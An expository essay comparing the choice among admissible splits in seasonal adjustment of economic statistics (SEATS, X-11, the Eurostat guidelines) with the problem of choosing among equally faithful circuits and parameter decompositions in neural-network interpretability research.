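Suppose a model scores 100 on a task if it has component A, component B or both, and 0 if it has neither. Removing either component alone leaves the score at 100 because the other remains. If we credit each component with the loss caused by removing it, both get 0, and the credits account for none of the score. If we instead start with neither component and credit each with the gain from adding it alone, both get 100, and the credits add up to twice the score.

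Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, attributes the first failure to the definition of causation used in most interpretability experiments. Under this definition, something is a cause if the effect would have been different without it, so the experiments miss causes that are each sufficient to produce the effect on their own.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, always produces shares that add up to the total. Each component's share is the average amount it raises the score when the components are added one at a time, across every possible order. Whichever of A and B is added first gets 100 and the other gets 0, so each averages 50.

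Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two scores are added together, each component's share of the sum is its two separate shares added together. Calculating the shares exactly requires the score of every subset of components. For 12 neurons that means 4,096 measurements, which Yavuz compiled in a table, but the connections of a whole language model have far too many subsets to measure.

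So the Shapley value gives a unique split, but very different mechanisms can have the same one:

| How A and B produce a score of 100 | Credit by removing one | Credit by adding one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 each | 100 each | 50 each |
| Both are needed | 100 each | 0 each | 50 each |
| Each contributes 50 | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |

An engineer who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know which row applies, because removing A has no effect in the first row, ends the behaviour in the second, and halves the score in the third. The two simpler methods together distinguish the rows, although neither gives shares that always add up.

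The Shapley value also depends on the list of parts, so A's share can change even when A itself does not. Suppose B turns out to be two attention heads. If either head can do the job alone, there are three interchangeable components, and A's share drops from 50 to 33. If B works only when both heads are present, A's share rises to 67.

If B is a backup that switches on only when A is missing, A produces the whole score in the normal run, yet the Shapley value still gives B half the credit. A researcher can tell whether this is the case by removing A while holding B at its normal, inactive value. The score then falls to 0, which shows that A produced it. If both components had been active and each sufficient, the score would have stayed at 100.

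### When causes interact

*The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), by the biologist Richard Lewontin, makes a more basic objection to dividing up causes. It criticises attempts to say what share of a human trait is due to genes and what share to the environment. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each person laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't use the amounts of bricks and mortar to work out how much of the wall each person built.

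Statisticians can still calculate how much of the *variation* in a trait is associated with variation in each cause, but Lewontin pointed out that the result describes a particular population in a particular range of environments. Suppose one component of a network produces a signal and another multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, like a volume control. All the variation in the output comes from the signal on prompts where the control stays at 1, and from the control on prompts where the signal is constant. The shares therefore depend on the prompts, even though the mechanism is the same.

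Lewontin's alternative was to study how the outcome depends on each combination of causes. For a network, this means reporting the scores of different subsets of components instead of reducing them to one share for each component.

The objection does not apply where effects add up, and researchers can check whether they do. In the two-step questions, Yavuz found that only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. But Yavuz selected the neurons largely for their individual effects. If two neurons can each fully compensate for the loss of the other, neither would have shown an effect on its own, so this selection would probably have missed them.

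## How do statistical offices settle on one split?

A statistical office cannot run such experiments on an economy, and it has to publish one adjusted jobs figure every month, so it needs a rule for choosing among the admissible splits. Statisticians have proposed several rules, with different justifications.

### As much noise as possible in the irregular

The canonical rule assigns as much white noise as possible to the irregular part. In the trend-plus-noise example with θ = 0.5, it selects the split with a noise variance of 0.5625, which has the smoothest trend. Maravall and Planas trace the rule to Box, Hillmer and Tiao (1978) and to Pierce's *Seasonal Adjustment When Both Deterministic and Stochastic Seasonality Are Present* (1978). They cite Burman (1980) and Hillmer and Tiao (1982) as the basic references for the adjustment methods that use the rule.

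Among the splits that meet the other requirements, Pierce chooses the one whose seasonal part has the smallest variance, reasoning that an adjustment should "extract no more than necessary" from the series. This rule is meant as a fallback for cases where analysts share no firm prior knowledge and the data don't clearly indicate which split to use.

The other requirements are conventions too. Pierce counts anything that recurs every year as seasonal unless the analyst knows otherwise. Suppose a policy of restraint lowers the money supply by $500 million in five successive Januaries. An analyst who knows about the policy can allow for it, but otherwise the dip becomes part of the seasonal pattern. Pierce also treats a changing seasonal pattern as random and calls this the most arbitrary of the assumptions. A formula in which the pattern changes with time might fit about as well.

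The canonical rule is built into SEATS, a Bank of Spain program that many offices use. According to *SEATS decomposition*, part of the documentation for the widely used seasonal adjustment package JDemetra+, the rule makes the trend and the seasonal part as stable as possible but makes revisions larger.

SEATS also needs rules for movements that are not white noise. It fits a forecasting model to the whole series, then assigns the model's pieces to components. Suppose one piece is a disturbance that keeps 60 per cent of its size from one month to the next. It goes to the trend if the user has set the trend threshold at 50 per cent, and to a fourth, "transitory" component if the threshold is 70 per cent. The adjusted series contains both components, so this setting affects only the published trend. Another setting, which determines how close a cycle must be to a seasonal frequency to count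 as seasonal, can change the adjusted series itself.

### Restricting the form of each part

Structural models reach a unique split by making a different assumption. The trend-plus-noise example has three unknowns: the variance of the trend's monthly change, the correlation between neighbouring trend changes, and the variance of the noise. The data give only two equations, so any rule for choosing a split has to add a third. The structural model sets the correlation to zero, which makes the trend a random walk and the noise variance 0.5. The canonical rule instead requires a trend from which no more white noise can be removed.

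A random walk is simple and familiar, but that doesn't show that the economy's trend follows one. Maravall and Planas suggest that econometricians may prefer such models out of habit, because they have traditionally made their models identifiable by setting coefficients to zero. They question whether that is the best kind of restriction here, since it leaves noise in the trend that could be removed.

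### Components defined by a calculation

X-11, which the US Census Bureau introduced in 1965, computes the components with moving averages instead of starting from a model of them. In effect, the components are whatever those averages produce. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) contrasts the methods that grew out of X-11 with model-based methods, the most popular of which is the Bank of Spain's.

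In outline, X-11 estimates the trend with a moving average and removes it, leaving the seasonal and irregular parts. It then separates these by averaging each calendar month over neighbouring years. According to JDemetra+'s *X11 decomposition*, the refined seasonal estimate usually comes from a "3×5" average, an average of three successive five-year averages. The seasonal effect for one January therefore draws on seven Januaries, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 3/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. A further step adjusts the effects so that they roughly cancel out over a year.

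Suppose mild weather adds 15,000 jobs in a single January. If we ignore the other steps, the 3×5 average raises that January's seasonal effect by 3,000, so the adjusted figure includes only 12,000 of the extra jobs. It also raises the seasonal effect by 3,000 in the Januaries one year before and after, by 2,000 two years away and by 1,000 three years away, so the adjusted figures for those months are too low by the same amounts. To limit these errors, X-11 repeatedly searches the irregular part for extreme values and re-estimates the components from a corrected series.

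Pierce observes that the designers of such averages apparently had no particular model in mind. They wanted averages that worked for the patterns economists commonly see. Other researchers later worked out which model would make X-11's averages close to optimal, and many economic series resemble it. But X-11 does a poor job of adjusting series that differ greatly from that model. For example, if the true seasonal pattern is fixed, X-11 can remove too much, because it allows the pattern to change and so treats some of the irregular movement as a change in that pattern.

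### Two canonical splits

Seasonal adjustment requires only two parts, the seasonal part and the adjusted series, which contains everything else. The canonical rule then has two versions. One puts all the movable noise in the adjusted series and leaves the seasonal part noise-free. The other puts it all in the seasonal part, which makes the adjusted series as smooth as possible.

Maravall and Planas describe a user for each split. A central bank may want a smooth adjusted series so that it does not overreact to noise. An analyst may want to remove only the seasonal pattern and keep the noise. If a snowstorm keeps 30,000 people off work one January, the analyst will see most of the drop in the adjusted figure, while the central bank's version will assign much of it to the seasonal part. Maravall and Planas think either split could be justified in principle, even though it is odd to call a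 single snowstorm seasonal.

### The smallest estimation error

Maravall and Planas propose using precision to choose between the two. After adopting a split, an analyst still has to estimate its parts, and some splits allow more precise estimates than others. The parts must add up to the observed total, so there is only one error to consider. If the estimate of the seasonal part is 5,000 too high, the adjusted figure is 5,000 too low.

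They prove that one of the two canonical splits always has the smallest error variance. The trend-plus-noise example shows why. With θ = 0.5 and a noise variance of n, the error variance for months in the middle of a long series is

n − (4/3)n²

This is zero when n = 0, rises to 0.19 when n = 0.375, and falls to 0.14 when n reaches its limit of 0.5625. A curve that rises and then falls has its lowest point at one end, and the two ends are the canonical splits. In general the coefficients are different, but the curve always bends the same way.

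To find which end is lower, the analyst compares how much weight the estimate of each part, in its noise-free form, puts on the current month's figure. The part with the larger weight should get all the noise. Roughly speaking, this is the more erratic part, so when the seasonal pattern is stable and the trend is not, the rule supports the usual practice of keeping the noise in the adjusted series.

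Maravall and Planas work out the errors for several models, including these two. The unit is the variance of the unpredictable shock that hits the series each period:

| Model | Where the noise goes | Error variance, newest figure | Error variance, final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Adjusted series | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| Quarterly | Seasonal part | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| Monthly | Adjusted series | 0.263 | 0.125 |
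| Monthly | Seasonal part | 0.293 | 0.116 |

In the quarterly model, moving the noise to the seasonal part cuts the final error variance by more than two thirds. In the monthly model, the best split for the newest figure is not the best one for the historical record. Maravall and Planas suggest that an agency might then publish the series with the most precise history and use the one with the most precise newest figure internally for short-term policy. They add that the two criteria tend to favour different splits only when the difference in precision is small.

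Precision has a weakness as a criterion. Each split's error is measured against the parts that the split itself defines, so a low error may mean only that the analyst has chosen an easier quantity to estimate. In the trend-plus-noise example, the most precise split is the one with n = 0. Its error is zero because its trend is the series itself, but it doesn't separate the trend from the noise.

### Is there a true seasonal part?

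Maravall and Planas report that Watson (1987) takes the opposite approach and chooses the admissible split with the *largest* estimation error. This makes sense if one of the splits is true and nobody knows which, because the office then wants a formula that will not do too badly whichever split is true.

We can check this in the same example. Suppose the true noise variance is n, but the office uses the formula that would be best if it were m. The error variance is then n − (8/3)mn + (4/3)m², which gives these figures:

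| Noise variance the office assumes | Error if the truth is 0 | Error if it is 0.375 | Error if it is 0.5 | Error if it is 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trend is the series itself) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.375 (Watson's choice) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (random-walk trend) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.5625 (smoothest trend) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Assuming a variance of 0.375 gives an error of 0.19 whatever the truth is. Every other formula does better in some cases but has a larger maximum error. Statisticians call the choice of 0.375 minimax because it minimises the maximum error.

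Maravall and Planas consider only cases where the assumed and true variances are equal, because they think there is no separate truth to get wrong. They describe their disagreement with Watson as philosophical. Watson believes that one of the admissible seasonal parts is the real one, whereas they hold that "reality does not provide for a particular allocation of noise". They see trends and seasonal parts as tools that analysts design, so they think it is sensible to pick the most precise one.

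In the quarterly model above, Watson's rule selects the split with a noise-free seasonal part because that split has the largest error of all the admissible splits. Maravall and Planas's rule selects the split at the opposite extreme.

More data on the total would not settle the question, but other evidence might help if the parts had separate causes. For instance, an office that knew which jobs shops had created for Christmas could compare them with its estimate of the seasonal part. But it would still have to decide whether an unusually large Christmas intake was seasonal or irregular, and it could not decide that from the hiring records. Maravall and Planas have the better argument on this point. The drawback of their view is that the margin of error around an adjusted figure no longer indicates how far the figure may be from the truth, as it normally would, but only how far it may be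 from a quantity the office has chosen to define.

### Why adjust at all?

If the parts are tools, we can ask what they are for. Bell and Hillmer (1984) raise this question through the history of seasonal adjustment in *Issues Involved with the Seasonal Adjustment of Economic Time Series*.

Seasonal adjustment became popular among American economists after Warren Persons published a method in 1919 for separating a series into a long-run tendency, a cycle, a seasonal movement and a remainder. Nobody then had a statistical model that could describe a seasonal series adequately. Economists also came to doubt that any simple formula could describe a trend, so they relied on moving averages and sometimes hand-drawn curves. Removing the seasonal pattern first was a practical way to study the business cycle.

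In 1954 Julius Shiskin began running seasonal adjustments on a Univac computer at the Census Bureau, which made it possible to adjust large numbers of series. Bell and Hillmer see this as a turning point. Analysts had previously adjusted data for their own purposes, but now publishers of data were expected to do it for everyone.

By the 1980s, analysts had models and software that could handle many seasonal series without splitting them. A model of the unadjusted jobs count can include the December rise and still produce forecasts. Bell and Hillmer therefore found it unclear what adjustment generally adds. They justified it as a way to make data simpler for people without statistical training, provided little information is lost. They found the existing research on how much is lost inconclusive.

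Since publishers had to adjust anyway, Bell and Hillmer also discussed how to do it. They wanted statisticians to define the seasonal part explicitly so that others could examine a method's assumptions. They dismissed most comparisons based on what a "good" adjustment should look like, and argued that the most important test is whether a method is consistent with the information about seasonality in the data.

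That test can expose a bad model, such as one that assumes a fixed seasonal pattern when the pattern is clearly changing, but it can't be used to choose between splits of the same model. Bell and Hillmer accept that some arbitrary elements will always remain.

### The European guidelines

In Europe, statisticians have turned many of these choices into written conventions. Eurostat's *ESS guidelines on seasonal adjustment* (2015), issued by the European Union's statistical office and updated in 2024, list the options for each step and grade them A (best), B (acceptable) or C (to be avoided). The 2015 edition states that seasonality "cannot be precisely defined" and that different approaches may give different results. It aims to make results comparable across countries.

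The guidelines give an A to model-based methods like SEATS and to X-11 and its successors. Structural models get a B if the software fully handles calendar effects and outliers and provides adequate diagnostics. Other methods get a C. An office choosing between the two A-rated methods should consider statistical tests and its own past practice. Two offices can therefore both follow the top-rated advice and publish different figures from the same data.

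Eurostat's guidelines are firmer about what an adjusted series should contain. It should show the full trend and the full irregular part, so that strikes, large orders and extreme weather stay visible. This suits the analyst who wants to remove only the seasonal pattern, rather than the central bank that wants a smooth series.

Some effects are harder to assign to a single part. Easter falls in April more often than in March, so part of its effect recurs every year and belongs to the seasonal part. The rest depends on Easter's date that year, and the office removes it separately as a calendar effect.

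A harsh winter also reduces construction, and an office could estimate the loss and remove it from its figures. Eurostat advises against this because builders often catch up in spring. If an office removed the winter shortfall but not the spring recovery, its figures would make the economy look stronger than it was. Eurostat gives a C to the practice of adjusting for as many such effects as possible.

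### Where unusual events go

Eurostat also has a convention for outliers, which are abnormal values that could distort the estimated seasonal pattern:

| Type of outlier | What happens to the series | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | One abnormal value | Irregular |
| Temporary change | A jump that fades away | Irregular |
| Level shift | A sudden, lasting jump | Trend |
| Ramp | A gradual move to a new level | Trend |
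| Temporary level shift | A jump that lasts for a limited time | Trend |
| Seasonal break | A lasting change in one month's usual effect | Seasonal |

For the first five types, the office estimates the size of the outlier, takes it out while estimating the seasonal pattern, then puts it back. The event stays visible in the adjusted series but has little influence on the seasonal part. A seasonal break belongs to the seasonal part, so the adjustment removes it.

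A jump that fades away can be hard to tell from one that ends after a while, yet the first goes to the irregular part and the second to the trend. The newest month is even harder to classify because there is only one observation. If employment falls by an unexpected 50,000, the cause may be a strike (an additive outlier) or factory closures (a level shift), and that single figure can't distinguish them. The choice doesn't matter for the adjusted figure, which includes both the trend and the irregular part, but it does matter for anyone who uses the trend.

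If the fall is a seasonal break, it should disappear from the adjusted figure. Statistical tests can't detect a seasonal break at the end of a series either, so Eurostat relies on what is known about the causes of seasonality. Most of these causes, such as Christmas and the length of the months, are stable, so an office should assume that the break is not seasonal unless it has a clear reason to think otherwise. Similarly, it should treat the abrupt effects of a financial crisis as outliers, assuming that they will not recur every year with about the same strength.

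These decisions can't be left entirely to software. A fully automatic procedure for outliers gets only a B. To earn an A, the office has to use outside information, and it should include an outlier that has a clear explanation, such as a strike, even if the effect falls somewhat short of statistical significance.

### Adjusting a total or its parts

An office that publishes employment by industry can adjust the total directly or adjust each industry and add up the results. The two methods generally give different answers.

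Suppose shops normally employ 100,000 people and 20 per cent more in December, while software firms employ 100,000 all year round. Total employment then rises by 10 per cent in December, from 200,000 to 220,000. Some years later, software firms have grown to 200,000 employees, so the December count is 320,000. If the office removes the December effect from each industry and adds the results, it gets 100,000 + 200,000 = 300,000. If it adjusts the total directly, using the old 10 per cent effect, it gets about 291,000. The direct estimate of the December effect will eventually fall to 6.7 per cent, but in the meantime the two figures differ by about 9,000 jobs.

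In this example the indirect method is right, because each industry's pattern is simple and stable. In practice, series for single industries may be too erratic to adjust well, and seasonal patterns too small to detect in the parts may add up to a visible one in the total. Eurostat considers the choice open because neither theory nor evidence consistently favours one method. It recommends the direct method when the parts have similar seasonal patterns and the indirect method when the patterns differ significantly. Offices may also consider whether users want the published parts to add up to the total. Eurostat gives its lowest grade, C, only to a choice made without any justification.

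The abstract of *Direct Versus Indirect Approach in Seasonal Adjustment* states that "subjective motives or practical convenience" usually determine which approach is used, and the paper proposes indicators to make the choice more objective. Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, has decided to keep adjusting its industrial production and turnover data directly. It cites the 2024 edition of the European guidelines, plans to review its models every year, and may reconsider the approach in the longer term.

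## What rule could single out one split of a model?

Statistical offices obtain a single seasonally adjusted figure by agreeing on a rule, such as assigning as much white noise as possible to the irregular part. Interpretability researchers have proposed several rules but have not agreed on one. For each rule, we can ask whether a solution always exists, whether it is unique and stable, and whether it is practical to compute.

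### The smallest faithful circuit

Smaller circuits are usually easier to understand, so one rule is to choose the smallest faithful circuit, where "faithful" means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour to within a chosen tolerance. A smallest faithful circuit always exists, because the whole network is faithful and has finitely many subsets.

It can be hard to find, though. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network with six components and two inputs, each 0 or 1. One component passes on the second input, two pass on the first input, two compute the XOR of both inputs, and the last always gives 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six values. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so the two matching pairs cancel and the network returns its second input.

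A common search method starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the circuit stays faithful. Here it can remove the component that always gives 0, but then it stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Yet the first component alone is a faithful circuit, and so is any pair of one component that passes on the first input and one that computes XOR. Removing any component from one of these five circuits makes it unfaithful, but the circuit with only the first component is the smallest.

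Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the search ends at a circuit with no removable group of components, though a different faithful circuit may be smaller. To find the smallest, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components such that every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each group. The smallest set with a member from every group is the smallest faithful circuit. On small image classifiers, this method sometimes proved that a circuit was as small as possible. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that finding the smallest circuit is intractable, so the method is unlikely to succeed on large models.

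Even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a unique smallest circuit. If the two components that pass on the first input passed on the second instead, the toy network would still return its second input, but three single-component circuits would tie for smallest. We could break the tie by taking the first on the list, but that choice would not be based on anything about the network.

Near-ties are a bigger problem because they make the answer unstable. Suppose circuit A has 100 connections and gets 95.2 per cent of answers right, while circuit B has 101 connections and gets 95.8 per cent right. The rule selects A if we require 95 per cent, but B if we require 95.5 per cent. The two may share hardly any connections, so a small change in the required accuracy can replace almost the whole explanation. The canonical rule for trends doesn't have this problem, because a split that almost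 satisfies it has almost the same trend.

Near-ties seem to be common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes searches for small sets of components that are enough to make a model predict a particular token. Searches from two different starting points found sets that shared, on average, 31 per cent of the components appearing in either set, and a fifth of the pairs had no components in common. The counting argument described earlier relied on the right answer having a clear lead. According to Chen and colleagues, under a linear approximation, two circuits both give the right answer if their contributions to the scores differ by less than half that lead.

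### The shortest description

Counting components ignores how complicated each one is. The minimum description length principle accounts for this by selecting the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from this principle and argues that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and misses the network's deeper structure.

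A shortest description always exists, since lengths are whole numbers of bits, but several descriptions may tie. If a description can be any computer program, no algorithm can find the shortest one in every case. Researchers therefore allow only certain kinds of description, and their choice affects which split has the shortest description.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) groups small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms, which requires choosing whether to merge pieces or keep them separate. Suppose there are 1,024 mechanisms, so naming the one in use takes 10 bits, and describing its contents takes α bits per piece. Two of the pieces are each used 100 times, including 50 times together. Describing them as separate mechanisms takes 200 × (10 + α) bits. A single mechanism containing both would be used 150 times and take 150 × (10 + 2α)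 bits, which is fewer if α is less than 5.

Here the network has one mechanism with α = 4 and two with α = 6. Our choice of α reflects how much we value a short account of each input relative to one that reuses the same mechanisms across many inputs, and the network doesn't determine that preference. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and seldom used the grouping in their analysis.

They also point out that researchers have not settled what to describe. Sparse autoencoders give short descriptions of a model's activity, while their own method gives short descriptions of the weights it uses. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, but nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a computation is.

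### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of other lists of the same length, each a candidate mechanism. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One of the lists should contain exactly those weights. Removing it should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

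Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the parts to minimise three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the parts.
- **Minimality:** the error that results when the network runs on only the k parts with the most influence on the current input. The method estimates influence from gradients, which measure how sensitively the output responds to small changes in the weights.
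- **Simplicity:** a penalty on parts that have a high rank or extend over more layers than necessary. A matrix of rank 1 reads from one direction and writes to one direction, while a matrix of rank 50 needs fifty such pairs.

The losses for faithfulness, minimality and simplicity have to be used together, because a split can satisfy two of them and fail the third. Treating the whole network as a single part is faithful and minimal but not simple. Splitting it into individual weights gives simple parts that add up correctly, but every input requires a huge number of them.

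*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the gradients and the fixed number k, which made the first method unreliable. It splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and trains small helper networks to predict each piece's importance for the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.

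This version has four losses. One requires the pieces to add up to the original weights. Two require the network to give its original output despite the random shrinking, one with all layers affected at once and the other with one layer affected at a time. The last penalises importance, so that a piece gets a high importance value only if shrinking it changes the output.

Both groups tested their methods on small networks that squeeze several inputs into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. The researchers take the right answer to be one part for each input, consisting of that input's column of weights. The table gives the cosine similarity between the parts and the right columns, followed by their relative size. A perfect result is 1 for both:

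| Network | Attribution-based version | Stochastic version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 numbers | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 numbers | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 inputs in 2 numbers, plus an identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |

The identity matrix in the last network passes on the two numbers unchanged. A sparse autoencoder could describe this step with five features, one for each input, but parameter decomposition can't gain anything by splitting the matrix into five matching pieces. Suppose the five inputs correspond to five directions spaced evenly around a circle, and each piece reads and writes along one of them. The pieces add up to the identity matrix only if each has a strength of 0.4. Keeping just the piece for the active input would return only 0.4 of that input, so the network would still need the other pieces.

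The stochastic version correctly found two pieces for the identity matrix, but any two perpendicular axes in the plane give such a pair, so the choice of pieces is arbitrary. The researchers solve this by treating pieces that are always active together as one mechanism. Here that mechanism is the whole matrix, which is the same whichever axes the training finds.

### When the two versions disagree

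Another toy network has 50 neurons and must compute 100 simple functions, one for each input. Both versions split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts. The attribution-based version also split the output weights into about 100 parts, while the stochastic version produced a single block of rank 50.

Before running the stochastic version, the researchers were unsure which of these answers to expect. They now think the block is right and that a bad choice of k caused the other result. Their evidence is that the stochastic split matches the neurons' contributions more closely and mixes up the functions less. Still, two closely related rules gave very different numbers of mechanisms in a network they had designed themselves.

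The strength of the penalties can matter too. When the penalty on importance was too high, the stochastic version also broke the block into roughly one piece per input. The 2026 paper reports that this mostly disappears after a technical change to the training, so the optimiser was probably at fault rather than the rule. It would be harder to tell an optimiser fault from a fault in the rule in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows.

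### A whole language model

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is the first of the three that its developers applied to a full language model, one with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token.

Bushnaq and colleagues added two main losses. The first replaces some of the random shrinking with an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant pieces. The second discourages pieces that do several jobs, using a penalty that grows faster than the number of times a piece is needed. Before weighting, the penalty is about 4,480 for one piece that the model needs 500 times, but about 3,990 in total for two pieces that it needs 250 times each. Splitting a piece that does two rarely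 overlapping jobs therefore lowers the penalty.

The full set of weights can always be recovered, because the method keeps any difference between the pieces and the original matrices as a remainder. The claims about individual inputs are less exact. With only the pieces of non-zero importance, the model performs about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. The adversary can also still make the reduced model's predictions differ greatly from the original's. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320.

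The method also did not settle on one set of pieces. Between runs with different random seeds, the average similarity of the best-matching pieces was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This measure is demanding because it multiplies the similarity of the directions a piece reads from by that of the directions it writes to, but even the separate directions scored only about 0.5. Transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a perceptron, scored 0.81 with their usual training.

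Low agreement between runs also weakens one argument for the method. Bushnaq and colleagues report that larger decompositions rarely split a piece into several. Only 2.7 per cent of pieces in their smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for transcoders of two sizes. But if pieces from different runs seldom match at all, we would expect few to have more than one match anyway.

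Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components" rather than one true set. Their results can't show whether this is true, because training may have failed to reach the best solution.

The decomposition took considerable computation, with 400,000 training steps on about a quarter as much text as the model itself was trained on. Based on its published dimensions, the helper network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

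### Naming a class instead of a member

If many circuits and algorithms fit a model, we might group the equivalent ones instead of trying to choose one. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They want to determine whether two models share an interpretation without specifying it. If a small model were equivalent to a large one, for example, researchers could study the small one instead.

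The test makes variants of each of the two models by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. Two models count as close if a linear map can convert one's activity into the other's with little error. If the two original models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score runs from 0, when a model's own variant is always closer, to 1, when there is no systematic difference.

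Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the scores also reflected degrees of similarity. On the naming task (Anna, Tom and the bag), scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division.

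The guarantees concern the distance between two interpretations, which is zero if they have exactly the same implementations. In simplified form, they are

distance ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + difference in activity + errors

distance ≥ (difference in activity − errors) / (L + 1)

The spread of an interpretation is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. Sun and Toneva call this interpretive compression. L measures how strongly the activity can respond to a small change in the circuit. If the activity differs by 0.5, the errors are 0.1 and L is 1, then the interpretations must be at least 0.2 apart.

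Similar activity does not guarantee similar interpretations. Even if the activity is identical and there are no errors, two interpretations that each have a spread of 0.4 could be 0.8 apart. A vague interpretation, such as "the model outputs the right name", has a large spread because very different networks implement it, so the first guarantee is useful only for fairly detailed interpretations.

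The test also needs a circuit to start from, to identify which components it can safely change. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took circuits from earlier studies. If another circuit for the task was just as good, starting from it might have produced different variants.

Approximate equivalence doesn't sort models into separate classes either. If we count models as equivalent when they are at most 0.2 apart, model A may be equivalent to B and B to C, while A and C are 0.4 apart and so not equivalent. We would therefore have to choose where to draw the boundaries between classes.

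### Training networks that allow fewer splits

Developers can train a network to have a clearer structure, whereas no one can redesign an economy to have a clearer seasonal pattern. Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that developers should train networks this way. Ordinary training rewards a model only for its outputs, so we have little reason to expect one particular internal arrangement. We can apply any reversible transformation to a layer's activity and undo it in the next step without changing what the model does.

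Srinivas compares this with a problem in gradient-based explanations. The functions x and x + sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3, so explanations based on slopes would differ. Requiring the function to be smooth, say with a slope of at most 2, rules out the second function. It still allows x + 0.1 sin(2πx), whose slope at whole numbers is about 1.6, so the requirement makes the explanations more alike but not unique.

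For internal features, Srinivas suggests similar constraints during training but leaves open which ones would work. Requiring a smooth output would not be enough, because we could still scramble a layer and undo the change without affecting the output.

A more direct approach is to remove connections. In November 2025 OpenAI presented weight-sparse transformers, language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. This greatly reduces the number of possible circuits, because a network with 20 connections has about a million subsets of them, while one with 10 has about a thousand. But several of the remaining subsets may still each reproduce the same behaviour, and in the small logic networks discussed earlier, training for sparsity was only weakly linked to having a unique circuit.

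Training for structure also doesn't help with models that already exist. A developer would have to train a new model and accept any loss in performance from the constraint. The explanation would then apply to the new model, but not necessarily to the one it replaced.

### Do we need the actual mechanism?

A pragmatist about interpretability wants explanations that help predict and control a model, and doesn't mind if several do so equally well. On this view, if two splits predict the same result for every input and every intervention we care about, choosing the wrong one can't lead to a bad decision. Bushnaq and colleagues provide some support for this. They changed which emoticons the model predicts by editing a single piece of their decomposition, even though another random seed might have given different pieces.

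A realist holds that a network has certain mechanisms and that an explanation is wrong if it names others. Braun and colleagues lean this way when they complain that some descriptions fail to carve a network "at its joints", although they leave open whether such mechanisms exist. The realist's best safety argument is that developers can't test every input a model will meet, so they have to rely on an account of how it works, and a false account may fail on the inputs they haven't tested.

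We can test both positions on an example from Bushnaq and colleagues. For every known input, we make up a separate part that gives the right output, and we declare all the other parts unimportant for that input. One further part makes the weights add up correctly. This split is a lookup table. It predicts the known outputs as well as a split that describes the network's real computation, but it can't predict the output for a new input.

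A pragmatist can reject the lookup table too, because it fails to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. It also fails under intervention. If several parts are unimportant for an input, we should be able to remove, keep or shrink them in any combination without changing the output. The lookup table's made-up parts would interfere with each other, so they fail this test even on the known inputs.

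A completely strict version of that test would reject some splits that most researchers would want to accept. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down. Removing all of them changes nothing, but removing only the downward ones raises the output by 0.5, so the split fails. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest requiring robustness only to the changes that people are likely to make, which makes the test for real mechanisms depend on a pragmatic choice.

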